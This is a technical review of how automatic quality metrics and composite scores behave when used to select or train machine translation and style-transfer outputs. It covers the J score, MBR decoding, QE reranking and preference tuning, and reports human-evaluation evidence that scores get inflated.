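At r = 0.6, the five-metric composite removes about a quarter of the inflation and improves the real gain by 9%, but 40% of the reported gain is still inflation. Adding a sixth metric of the same kind would lower the error variance only from 0.68 to 0.67, so adding one that makes different mistakes would help more. Trained translation metrics tend to share errors, which keeps r high. The same limit applies to ensembles used for MBR decoding and to composite rewards used in training.

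Combining components that measure different qualities also helps protect against inflated scores, since one component can catch what another misses. A system that copies its input gets a perfect similarity score but fails on style, while one that always outputs the same Shakespearean line passes on style but fails on similarity. When the component scores are multiplied, neither trick works, because a candidate must score reasonably well on every component to win. A candidate can still win if several components overrate it at once, and multiplying the scores doesn't protect a quality that no component measures.

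When a team adds a metric to its composite selection score, it can also no longer use it as a held-out metric.

### The J score

Outside translation, the best-documented case is style transfer, in which a system rewrites a sentence in another style while keeping its content. It might make an informal sentence formal or turn modern English into Shakespeare's. A good result needs the right style, the same meaning and fluent language, so a single score that combines all three is appealing.

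*Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) surveyed 23 papers in the field and found that only five combined these measures. Some of the five averaged each measure over the whole test set before combining the averages. To show the flaw in this, Krishna et al. built a system that does no style transfer. It copies some inputs unchanged and answers the others with a random sentence in the target style.

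The fake system's copies score well on similarity and its random sentences score well on style, so all its averages look respectable. On a formality dataset, the geometric mean of the three averages was 58.9 for the fake system, against 58.7 and 58.5 for two real systems. On a Shakespeare dataset, the fake system beat one of the two real systems.

Krishna and colleagues proposed combining the measures sentence by sentence, before averaging:

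J = average over sentences x of ACC(x) × SIM(x) × FL(x)

ACC is 1 if a classifier assigns the output to the target style and 0 otherwise. SIM is a similarity score, and FL is 1 if a second classifier accepts the sentence as fluent and 0 otherwise. J is the average similarity, with outputs that fail either classifier counted as zero. On the formality data, the fake system's J was 7.3, while the real systems scored 20.0 and 18.6.

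The gates also reject good text. Human-written references, with similarity fixed at 100, had a J of 83.8 on the formality data and 70.5 on the Shakespeare data, because the classifiers misjudged some of them. A system that selects its outputs by J could exceed these scores simply by avoiding phrasings that the classifiers reject.

#### Trade-offs between the parts

The three components trade off against one another. Pang lists models saved at different points in the same training run, and the trade-off varies widely among them. One version of a sentiment-transfer model put 79% of sentences into the target style and had a BLEU score of 7.6 against human references. Another put 53% into the target style and had a BLEU score of 11.2. Unchanged input had the highest BLEU score, 31.4, but only 2% of it was in the target style.

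Random sampling can also raise style accuracy while lowering similarity and fluency. Krishna and colleagues compared greedy output from their system, STRAP, with output sampled from a wide range of likely words. On the formality data, sampling raised style accuracy from 67.7 to 76.8, but similarity fell from 72.5 to 62.9, fluency from 90.4 to 77.4, and J from 45.5 to 38.3. Human ratings of similarity and fluency confirmed the decline, with J falling from 41.3 to 28.0 when they replaced the automatic scores.

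On a harder task, converting between tweets and Shakespeare, the same change raised J from 8.7 to 13.9. Sampling more than doubled style accuracy from 20.3, which outweighed losses of about 16% in each of the other two components. Because J is a product, each component's effect depends on its percentage change, so a one-point gain in style accuracy offsets a larger loss of meaning when accuracy starts low. Two teams that optimise J from different starting points may therefore improve quite different qualities.

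### How well composites agree with people

The J score spread to text detoxification, and *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still lists this kind of product among the ways to rank models. Because J multiplies its components, a high score on one does not ensure a high J. In the 2025 shared task, the classifier-gated system of Lai-Lopez and colleagues had a style accuracy of 0.922 but a J of 0.612.

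The 2024 version of J measured fluency poorly, using chrF overlap with a human rewrite. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* compared the metrics with human ratings of 20 systems in nine languages. chrF had almost no correlation with human fluency ratings in Arabic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian. The study's revised versions of J agreed with human ratings more than the 2024 version did in all nine languages.

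The revised versions replace chrF with a COMET-type model, and the 2025 task used a score of this type. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* describes the new fluency component, xCOMET, as having a near-perfect correlation with human fluency ratings. In the nine-language comparison, correlations for the COMET family are lower, ranging from weak in German and Hindi to moderate in Amharic and Russian.

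Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, tested geometric means on sentiment transfer and detoxification in up to three languages. They chose the established metric that best matched human ratings for each of style, content and fluency, then combined the three. The composite's correlation with human overall ratings ranged from −0.04 to 0.32. When GPT-4 was asked directly for an overall rating, its correlation ranged from 0.62 to 0.78, while that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.01 to 0.27.

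The fluency component probably caused much of the problem. It was perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, and its correlation with human fluency ratings never exceeded 0.17. Perplexity also has no upper limit, so its spread may have given it more influence than the other two components had.

Newer evidence is more favorable to composites. Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, collected ratings in ten languages for texts rewritten in the style of a given author or sample. They fitted 32 metrics, and combinations of them, to human ratings on one part of the data and tested them on another. They scored each metric on a scale from a constant guess to the agreement between human raters. Combinations helped most on style, where they scored roughly twice as high as the best single metric. Single metrics scored low on style, so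 the doubling starts from a low base, but the averaging formula would predict such a gain for metrics with largely separate errors. No single metric did well in every language and on every dimension.

### Systems that selected with the score they reported

*A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah et al., 2023) describes a style-transfer system that overlaps heavily with its evaluation. A language model repeatedly rewrites a sentence, and the system randomly accepts or rejects each rewrite, favouring those with low "energy". The energy is a weighted sum of a term from a style classifier and a term from a model that measures similarity to the input. The system runs ten of these rewriting chains per sentence and keeps the output with the lowest energy.

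The researchers then reported J, whose style component came from the same classifier that had steered the system. The similarity component also used the same underlying model as in selection, but compared the output with a human reference instead of the input. Only the fluency classifier had not been used in selection.

In translating Shakespeare into modern English, 97% of the new system's outputs passed the style classifier, compared with 81% of STRAP's. The new system's outputs were less similar to the references, scoring 0.344 against STRAP's 0.382. The composite score J was 0.320 for the new system and 0.293 for STRAP, a difference that was not statistically significant. The new system's lead in J would have disappeared if an independent classifier had accepted 89% of its outputs and nothing else had changed. Forristal and colleagues give no results from a second classifier, so the share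 it would have accepted is unknown.

Other leads in the same paper are too large to explain this way. For making informal sentences formal, the paper's method had a J of 0.504, compared with 0.225 for STRAP. The gap would close only if an independent classifier accepted about 41% of the outputs, down from 91%.

The paper also includes a fairer comparison, with a baseline that sampled 10 or 100 rewrites from the same language model and kept the one with the lowest energy. This gave the baseline the same advantage from the shared classifier. It did slightly better than the new system in two of the four directions (0.329 against 0.320 and 0.385 against 0.382) and clearly worse in the other two.

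In the 2025 detoxification task, the GemDetox team selected its outputs with J, the same score used to report results. The team sampled three rewrites of each toxic sentence, calculated J for each rewrite using the human reference, and kept the one that scored highest. A live system could not do this because it would have no reference. The team came first in both groups of languages, with an average J of 0.685 in the nine languages that had human-written training data and 0.643 in the other six.

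The lead in the first group was only 0.010 over the organisers' baseline model, mT0, which scored 0.675. The best of three candidates is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the pool's mean, so selection alone would add the whole lead if the J scores within a pool had a standard deviation of just 0.012. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* reports no score for a single unselected rewrite, which would have shown how much selection contributed.

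After the competition, the organisers rescored every entry, replacing the style and similarity components with a language model trained on human preferences. GemDetox fell to second among the systems in both groups. The paper ranks it third because it counts the human rewrites as an entry. A different team overtook it in each group, but GemDetox still had a higher average than either team over all fifteen languages. Its lead over mT0 in the first group grew to 0.030, though on a different scale. Selection does not appear to have inflated the original score much, and a large effect would be surprising with only three candidates. But the second score still included xCOMET, which had helped choose the outputs, so it was only partly independent.

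*SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (2024) describes a system that filtered candidate rewrites and then used preference training. It came first on the automatic score and second with human judges, a similarly small shift. A drop of one place is weak evidence of inflation, especially since that year's J matched human ratings poorly in general.

### Setting the weights

Small changes in weights can reverse a result. In the opening example, moving 0.05 of weight from style to meaning gives A a mean of 0.67 and B a mean of 0.68, so B wins. If a team tries several sets of weights on its test data and keeps the one that favours its system, that choice inflates the reported score. Lonkar therefore requires teams to fix weights, thresholds and limits before anyone looks at the test results.

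Weights set by hand are defensible when they express a priority, such as meaning before fluency, but often they only put the metrics on a similar scale. Forristal and colleagues adjusted their weights until the two energy terms had the same average size on the Shakespeare test set. This is a less serious use of test data than tuning for the highest J, but a development set would have worked as well. For the formality task, they then doubled the weight on style because too few outputs had changed style. Since the classifier behind the style term also supplied the ACC in J, the change made selection favor the component most open to inflation more strongly.

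The alternative is to learn the weights from human judgements. Pang proposes showing annotators a few hundred pairs of rewrites of the same sentence and fitting the formula so that the preferred rewrite scores higher by a margin. This method suits best-of-n, which also compares candidates for the same input. Pang advises fitting the formula separately for each dataset unless a team needs one score that works everywhere.

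Learned weights also need to be tested on held-out data. Mukherjee and colleagues chose metrics and tuned weights on the same human ratings they used for testing, and called the results "oracle" scores. Even with this advantage, the tuned combinations rarely added much. For content preservation in English sentiment transfer, the best combination correlated with human ratings at 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the best single metric. For English detoxification, it reached only 0.28, although one of its components reached 0.48 alone.

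A random split of the sentences may not be enough, because new systems make new kinds of mistakes. When *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* trained language models as judges, it split its data by system, training on the outputs of 14 systems and testing on those of the other six. A team that learns weights for a composite can do the same to check whether the weights still work on a system that wasn't used to set them.

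## Picking translations with a metric: what the experiments found

The fullest evidence on selection by metric comes from machine translation, because several teams have had people rate translations that a metric selected. Nearly all of these experiments use quality estimation (QE) reranking or minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding.

### How the two methods choose

Suppose a German sentence announces that a train leaves at 3 p.m., and a model samples three English translations:

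- A: "The train leaves at 3 p.m."
- B: "The train departs at 3 p.m."
- C: "The train's departure is at 5 p.m."

QE reranking scores each candidate translation against the German source and keeps the one with the highest score. If candidates A, B and C score 84, 85 and 87, it keeps C, even though C gives the wrong hour.

MBR decoding never needs a score against the source. It uses a reference-based metric and lets the candidates stand in for the missing human reference, a role in which researchers call them pseudo-references. Each candidate gets a score against each of the others:

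| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 92 | 70 | 81 |
| B | 92 | – | 76 | 84 |
| C | 70 | 76 | – | 73 |

B has the highest average and wins. In general, with a pool H of n candidates and a metric u, MBR keeps the candidate h that maximises

(1/n) Σ u(h, y), summed over every y in H

Ideally, the sum would include every translation a competent person might write. Nobody has that list, so the sum uses the model's own samples instead.

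In this example, comparing the candidates showed that C differed from the other two. If two of the three had given the wrong hour, MBR would probably have kept one of those two. QE reranking, by contrast, can reject an error that most of the pool shares, but if the QE metric badly overrates one strange candidate, nothing else in the procedure prevents that candidate from being selected.

MBR also requires more metric evaluations than reranking. Reranking needs one per candidate (*When is more search useful?*, 2026). MBR needs one per pair of candidates, so a pool of 128 takes about 16,000 evaluations for each sentence.

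After MBR decoding, teams usually publish the metric's score against a human reference instead of the average score against pseudo-references that they maximised. This removes some of the selection error, such as error from a chance resemblance to the pseudo-references. But if the metric penalises wrong numbers too little, it does so in both selection and reporting, and that error stays in the published score.

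### The human tests of 2022

Early results were encouraging. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022) tried MBR with BLEURT, a trained metric. Earlier work had mostly used overlap metrics. They sampled 1,000 translations per sentence from their own English–German model. Their baseline was beam search, which extends several partial translations in parallel to find a highly probable one. Professional translators then marked errors under MQM, which assigns 5 points to a major error and 1 to most minor ones.

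Beam search averaged 2.03 error points per sentence. MBR with two versions of BLEURT reduced this to 1.57 and 1.66, but BLEU fell from 34.3 to 29.2 and 25.4. A large drop in an overlap metric therefore does not necessarily mean that a translation got worse.

In the same study, MBR with a weaker translation model raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but translators' ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 fell from 4.31 to 3.55. QE reranking lowered ratings even with the stronger model, from 4.47 for beam search to 4.05 with one version of COMET-QE and 3.44 with the next. Some of the selected translations had nothing to do with the source sentence. Freitag and colleagues suggest that MBR is safer because it penalises candidates that differ from the rest of the pool.

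*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas et al., 2022) found a similar problem on four test sets. When translations were reranked with COMET-QE, scores on COMET, a closely related metric, rose on all four sets, while human ratings fell on all four, though in one case by only 0.01 on a five-point scale. For English–Russian, COMET rose from 0.536 to 0.621 and critical errors rose from 49 to 80.

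A composite selection score did better in that study. It was a weighted sum of four QE metrics and the translation model's probability, with weights tuned so that the selected translations would score well on COMET or another reference-based metric. When the target was COMET, human raters scored its selections 0.03 to 0.22 points higher than beam search output on all four test sets. Plain MBR with COMET beat beam search on three of the four.

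### Wrong numbers and names

MBR decoding can also test the metric, because it searches a pool for whatever the metric overrates. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used it to test COMET in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. From pools of 100 translations between English and German, MBR decoding with COMET repeatedly selected candidates with wrong numbers or misspelt names, even when most of the pool had them right. One source sentence described a musician who left a band in 1970, and the selected translation gave the year as 1980.

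The researchers checked every apparent mismatch in numbers by hand. The share of genuine errors depended on the selecting metric:

| Metric used for MBR | Numbers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ (a variant of chrF) | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version trained on MQM scores | 16.6% |

They then measured the blind spot directly by introducing small errors into good translations and recording how far the 2020 COMET score fell. Changing an ordinary noun lowered the score by 0.232 points on average, while the same kinds of changes lowered it by 0.068 in a name and only 0.037 in a number. COMET was comparing these texts with rough samples instead of proper references, which might have been part of the problem. With two human references in place of the samples, the penalties grew, but a damaged noun still lowered the score about five times as much as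 a damaged number.

This error is hard to remove. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples that contained wrong numbers or names and had lowered scores. Selecting translations with the retrained metric led to fewer such errors, but still more than beam search produced. The metric's average correlation with human scores stayed nearly the same after retraining, so that correlation gave little indication of whether the metric had this bias. These results concern old versions of COMET, and newer metrics may handle numbers better.

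### A large gain that people did not see

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, ran the most complete comparison of metric scores with human ratings. They used epsilon sampling, which excludes very improbable words, to draw 128 translations of each source segment from the large language model Gemini 1.0 Pro. They then selected translations from these pools with each of 17 metrics, twelve through MBR and five through QE reranking, although three of the metrics applied only to African or Indian languages. They scored the selected translations automatically in 14 language pairs.

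Raters then evaluated a subset of the systems on 400 segments in each of six language pairs: Chinese–English, and English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili. The same rater marked every translation of a given segment, so that a strict rater could not penalise one system more than another. MQM scores ran from 0 to 25, with lower scores better.

The table gives the main results. MetricX is an error score too, so lower is better. Higher is better for xCOMET and chrF. The automatic scores are averages over all 14 language pairs, and the human scores are averages over the six.

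| Output | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | chrF | Human-rated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 | 1.52 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 | 1.59 |
| QE reranking with MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 49.3 | 1.77 |
| MetricX-QE filter, then MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.6 | 50.7 | 1.53 |
| Average rank over many metrics | 1.09 | 85.2 | 57.4 | 1.27 |
| QE filter, then MBR, with several metrics but none based on overlap | 0.91 | 86.0 | 55.1 | 1.27 |

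MBR with MetricX cut the MetricX error score by 58%, while human-rated error rose from 1.52 to 1.59. The rise was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that quality did not improve and the whole gain in the MetricX score was inflation. Reranking with MetricX-QE made the translations significantly worse.

Checking the outputs with a different metric did not always reveal the problem. xCOMET-XXL was not used to select any of the outputs in the table, yet it rated the MetricX selections about three points above greedy output, so a team that checked only with xCOMET would have reported a confirmed gain. BLEURT and COMET-22, which are also trained metrics, rated the same selections slightly below greedy output.

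#### More fluent, less accurate

The breakdown for Chinese–English shows what selection changed:

| Output | Fluency errors | Accuracy errors | Other errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.42 | 1.72 | 0.42 | 2.56 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.28 | 2.57 | 0.30 | 3.15 |
| QE reranking with MetricX-QE | 0.24 | 2.54 | 0.27 | 3.05 |
| MBR with xCOMET-XXL | 0.27 | 2.44 | 0.33 | 3.04 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 0.32 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 2.65 |
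| Average rank over many metrics | 0.37 | 1.80 | 0.32 | 2.49 |

Picking translations with MetricX gave English that read better, with a third fewer error points for fluency. Style, terminology and local conventions (the "other" column) also improved. But accuracy errors rose by half, and because they were by far the largest group, the total got worse.

This was the worst case among the six language pairs. Greedy output and MetricX selections both averaged 1.39 over the other five, and in English–Hindi the selected output was better. Still, the accuracy score did not improve in any of the six pairs.

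In one example from the study, a customer phones a seller to ask whether an order has shipped. The Chinese reply means "not yet, it can go out this afternoon". MBR with MetricX and MBR with xCOMET-XXL both chose a fluent translation in which the seller says the item is not in stock yet. MetricX gave this translation an error score of 0.26, against 0.66 for the correct greedy version, while the human rater gave it 10 penalty points for inaccuracy. COMET-22 and a large version of CometKiwi, a QE metric, rated the chosen translation worse than the greedy one.

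Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MetricX favours such translations because it compares candidates only with one another, not with the source, so a translation with a fluent mistake can be selected if that mistake recurs in the pool. This can be only part of the explanation, because MetricX-QE does use the source and its selections had almost as many accuracy errors as MetricX's in Chinese–English.

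#### What the composite changed

The best results came from combining metrics by average rank. The version in the tables used all the metrics whose licences allow commercial use, a mixture of trained and overlap metrics that excluded xCOMET and CometKiwi. Human-rated error fell 16%, from 1.52 to 1.27, and was lower than for greedy output in all six language pairs. The researchers had chosen their ensembles using separate development data, not test results.

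A two-step version did equally well with less computation. It used QE metrics to cut each pool from 128 candidates to 32, then ran MBR on those 32 with several reference-based metrics.

The mix of metrics seems to matter more than using two steps. Filtering with MetricX-QE and then running MBR with MetricX also uses two steps and two metrics, but it scored 1.53, no better than greedy. The two metrics are closely related, so they probably share too many errors for the combination to help. In the late-order example, COMET-22 and CometKiwi disagreed with MetricX, and the broad ensembles chose translations without the claim about stock.

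Selecting translations with a composite gave a real gain, but the composite's component scores still could not measure it. MetricX, one of the components, showed a 31% reduction in error, while people found 16%. It also ranked the systems in the wrong order, with the selections made using MetricX alone far ahead of the ensemble's. The average rank itself is not useful as a published result, because it only compares candidates within one pool and some candidate always ranks first.

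### What happens sentence by sentence

Pombal and colleagues looked more closely at how the scores come apart. They used Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised for translation, with pools of 20 candidates and the WMT23 test data. These are the results for English–Chinese:

| Output | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 39.75 |
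| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 38.91 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 43.45 |

COMET scores rose by more than a point when COMET was used to select the translations. Earlier work estimated that with a lead of this size, people would agree on the better system more than 90% of the time, but that estimate comes from systems without metric interference. Unusually, in this language pair COMET and BLEURT scores each fell slightly when the other metric was used for selection. In the other three language pairs, MBR with COMET or BLEURT raised scores on all the trained metrics, while chrF and BLEU fell.

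Increasing the pool from 20 candidates to 50 raised COMET further, to 88.72, and made the fall in chrF slightly smaller. A larger pool gives MBR more chances to pick an overrated candidate, but it also provides more pseudo-references and so a steadier estimate of what the candidates have in common. The steadier estimate may explain why both scores went up.

The disagreement between the average scores came from about a third of the sentences. As a baseline, Pombal and colleagues compared greedy output from the 7-billion-parameter model with greedy output from a 70-billion-parameter version, an improvement that did not involve selecting outputs with a metric. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When the researchers compared the smaller model's greedy output with its COMET-selected output, the two metrics agreed for about 63% of sentences, but for roughly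 33% COMET rose while chrF fell.

This finding does not prove that the third was worse, because chrF also penalises good paraphrases. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the difference is real improvement, so they repeated the comparison with human scores from WMT24, again for English–Chinese. For the same difference in human score, COMET gave a larger lead to a Tower system that had used COMET for MBR than to GPT-4, which had not. The two systems also differ in other ways, so this result is supporting evidence of inflation but not a clean measurement of it.

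#### When a language model does the selecting

Pombal and colleagues found the same pattern with LLM judges. For Chinese–English, they used Prometheus 2 and InstructScore both to select outputs by MBR and to evaluate them. Higher is better for every score, including the negative ones.

| Output | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
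| MBR with Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
| MBR with InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 | 47.24 |
| MBR with COMET | 3.58 | −5.83 | 82.32 | 48.87 |

Each judge's score rose sharply when that judge selected the output, but only a little when the other judge did. COMET and chrF scores fell in both cases. Nobody rated these translations by hand, so the table doesn't show whether the judges or the translation metrics were right. Current judges are also much stronger than these two, though they still make errors, and selection can favor the outputs they overrate.

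### Later experiments, with bigger pools

Work from 2025 and 2026 supports both halves of the earlier evidence, the real gains and the inflated scores. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, sampled up to 1,024 translations per sentence from five Qwen2.5 models and reranked them with CometKiwi. Four bilingual annotators rated English–Japanese output under ESA, where higher is better:

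| Model size (parameters) | One random sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

These large improvements come from a single QE metric, but the test had only 50 segments per model. The baseline was also a random sample, so gains over greedy output would probably have been smaller.

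The results for English–Icelandic were very different. As the pool grew, scores rose steadily on every trained metric in the study, while chrF++ dropped substantially for all but the largest model. In one example, a single sample was garbled Icelandic with a CometKiwi score of 0.30. The top-scoring candidate among 256 contained a passage of Chinese and scored 0.41. The top-scoring candidate among 1,024 was a fluent translation of the English source, but almost entirely in Chinese, and scored 0.80. This is an example of extremal Goodhart. The models could barely write Icelandic, so an occasional output in good Chinese scored far higher than the rest of the pool. Evaluating with a different trained metric would not have exposed the problem.

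A rule outside the metrics can catch this failure. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a selector that weights MetricX at 0.70 and CometKiwi and xCOMET at 0.15 each, plus a penalty for output in the wrong language. The penalty removed all such output during selection, so a later repair step found none to replace. The penalty works because software can identify a text's language without judging its quality, but there is no equally simple check for a mistranslated clause.

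*Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) also found a loss of accuracy, though a milder one. It compared two ways of producing a pool of 30 translations, from which CometKiwi-XL selected one. The model either generated 30 independent samples or repeatedly revised its own translation when asked for a better one. On average across five languages, people rated the selected revisions as more fluent and better in style than the selected independent samples, but less accurate. MetricX-24 rated the revisions higher throughout. The metric may have contributed to the loss of accuracy, but so may the revision process, since the model can drift from the source as it rewrites. The selected revisions were still better than the model's first attempt in accuracy, fluency and style.

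*Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) tested several variants of MBR with several metrics. In every combination, the output scored disproportionately well on the metric that selected it, and larger pools made the effect stronger. The same happened in text summarisation, so the problem is not specific to translation.

One response is to use a better selector. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* reports that its round-robin voting, which compares candidates directly, correlated much better with human judgement than standard reranking methods. Using it to select translations should increase the real part of the gain, as direct comparison did for Landesberg's LLM judge.

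### Why the human results differ

People rated single-metric MBR above beam search in 2022 but not above greedy decoding in 2024. Kovacs and colleagues favour the explanation that translation models improved. In the 2022 English–German test, human translations had 0.39 error points, against 2.03 for beam search. In 2024, Gemini's greedy output scored better than the human references, and fluency errors made up only 0.29 of its 1.52 error points. If metrics are best at finding fluent candidates, they can improve little on a modern model's output, while their mistakes about accuracy do as much harm as before.

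The shrinking gains in the experiment by Tan and colleagues fit this account, although the random-sample baseline may exaggerate the trend. The 2022 results fit it less well, because MBR with BLEURT reduced more than fluency errors in English–German. Major mistranslations fell from 70 to 58, omissions from 18 to 7, and terms unsuited to their context from 151 to 98. MBR also made the smaller 2022 model's output worse, so a weak model does not guarantee a gain. Selection improves output only when the pool contains good candidates and the baseline leaves room for improvement.

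The metrics also differed: human raters in 2024 did not evaluate translations selected with BLEURT, which had produced the clear success of 2022. Kovacs and colleagues estimated from correlations that BLEURT would not have done better than the metrics they tested. But they could calculate those correlations only on translations that had already won a selection or served as a baseline, which are a poor guide to how BLEURT would rank a full pool. They also found no clear sign that unfamiliar kinds of text, such as speech transcripts and social media posts, had made the metrics less reliable.

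The studies compared selected output with different baselines: beam search in the 2022 studies, greedy decoding in Kovacs and colleagues, and one random sample in Tan and colleagues. None of them had people rate all three baselines from the same model, so their gains can't be compared directly. The 2024 comparison is the closest match for a team that would otherwise deploy greedy output. It found a benefit from selection only when the selecting score combined metrics that were different enough to offset one another's errors.

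## Training a system on the score

Selecting among outputs leaves the model unchanged. Developers can instead train the model on the score, so that its greedy output scores well without selection. They do this by filtering the training data by score, by tuning the model on pairs of outputs that a metric has ranked, or by reinforcement learning with the score as the reward.

To filter data, developers score a large collection of existing translations, usually with quality estimation (QE), and train only on the highest-scoring ones. The model then learns to imitate translations that score well.

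Preference tuning uses two outputs for the same source. The metric's ranking makes one of them the chosen output, y_w, and the other the rejected output, y_l. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method, adjusts the model to minimise

−log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)] )

Here π(y) is the probability the model gives to output y, π₀(y) is the same probability before tuning, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula rewards the model for making the chosen output more likely relative to the rejected one. Only the order of the two scores matters, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one.

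In reinforcement learning, the model writes new outputs during training and the metric scores them. Recent translation work mostly uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for a source, gives each a reward r, and calculates

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes outputs with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. For rewards of 80, 82, 84 and 90, A is −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. If the fourth translation scored 90 only because the metric overrates it, training pushes the model most strongly towards that mistake, and later groups will contain more translations like it.

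Because A is divided by the standard deviation, rewards of 83.96, 83.98, 84.00 and 84.06 give the same four values of A. When the outputs are almost equally good, noise in the metric can therefore affect training as much as a real difference would.

### Why outsiders cannot see it

If a system reranks its outputs, anyone who can run the model can compare its reranked output with its greedy output. But if the score influenced the model's weights, the greedy output is affected too. Pombal and colleagues point out that an unaffected version of the system may not exist, for example when developers used the score to filter the pre-training data.

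A team that fine-tunes someone else's model also inherits the effect of any metrics used to train it, and may not know which ones they were. Readers depend on what developers disclose, as they did with Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 2025 WMT entry trained on metrics.

### Filtering 10 million examples down to 80,000

Pombal and colleagues tested filtering on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. They took a random set of 80,000 from 10 million translated examples and, for each of three QE metrics (CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX), the 80,000 that scored highest. They trained a copy of the model on each set.

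The metrics selected very different data. CometKiwi's set shared about 6% of its examples with each of the other two filtered sets. The xCOMET and MetricX sets had only about 30 examples in common, whereas two random sets of this size would share about 640.

These are the English–Chinese results, with all three filtering metrics in QE mode:

| Training data | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | COMET | chrF |
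|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 76.78 | 24.36 |
| Chosen by CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 79.28 | 26.57 |
| Chosen by xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 77.51 | 26.13 |
| Chosen by MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 78.74 | 24.04 |

Each filtering metric gave its best score to the model trained on its own selections. The reference-based versions of xCOMET and MetricX did the same, so reporting with the other mode of the same metric did not remove the bias. Still, the filtered models beat the model trained on a random selection in 25 of 27 comparisons across the study's nine metrics.

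The bias was less consistent in the other three directions (English–German, German–English and Chinese–English). CometKiwi again favoured the model trained on its own choices, but xCOMET and MetricX in QE mode both gave CometKiwi's model a better score than their own. Filtering sometimes produced a worse model than random data did. In English–German, the model trained on xCOMET's choices had a chrF score of 39.6, against 50.8 for the model trained on random data. In German–English, the model trained on MetricX's choices did worse than the random-data model even on MetricX.

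Filtering with CometKiwi beat random sampling on all nine metrics in all four translation directions. BLEU and chrF, two of those metrics, are not trained and are less likely to share CometKiwi's errors, so the improvement is probably real. Its size is uncertain because nobody rated the translations by hand.

### Tuning on ranked pairs

Preference tuning depends on how often the metric ranks a pair correctly. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) checked this with 200 English–Spanish pairs from its training data. Annotators who did not know the metric's ranking preferred the higher-ranked translation in 112 pairs and the lower-ranked one in 66, with 22 ties. Excluding ties, the metric's ranking matched the annotators' preference 63% of the time.

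Random mistakes in the labels partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a bias, such as a metric's tendency to overrate fluent mistakes, does not. The paper acknowledges that its check cannot rule out such a bias. Its second human study is more reassuring, because annotators scored the tuned system's output above the baseline's on 200 test samples.

Preference tuning can also make a model worse. In *Better Literary Translation*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a large language model, Qwen3-235B, repeatedly revise Chinese translations of English literary sentences and grade each version on a five-point scale. The grades yielded about 180,000 training pairs. A model fine-tuned on the best translations scored 65.74 out of 100 with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. Further tuning on the pairs with DPO lowered the score to 63.39, and two related methods also lowered it.

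When Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it for GRPO, together with two other reward terms, the score rose to 67.25. They credit GRPO's exploration of new outputs during training, but say the theoretical reason remains open. Small differences between grades may also have contributed. More than half of the pairs they held back for testing differed by less than 0.25 points, and DPO treats such a pair the same as one with a gap of three points.

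### Earlier metrics as rewards

Training on the reported metric predates neural translation. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, adjusted the weights that combined a translation system's parts to maximize its score on a chosen metric. The system generally did best on the metric used for tuning, and the method became standard. Such systems had few weights to adjust, which limited how much tuning could inflate the score.

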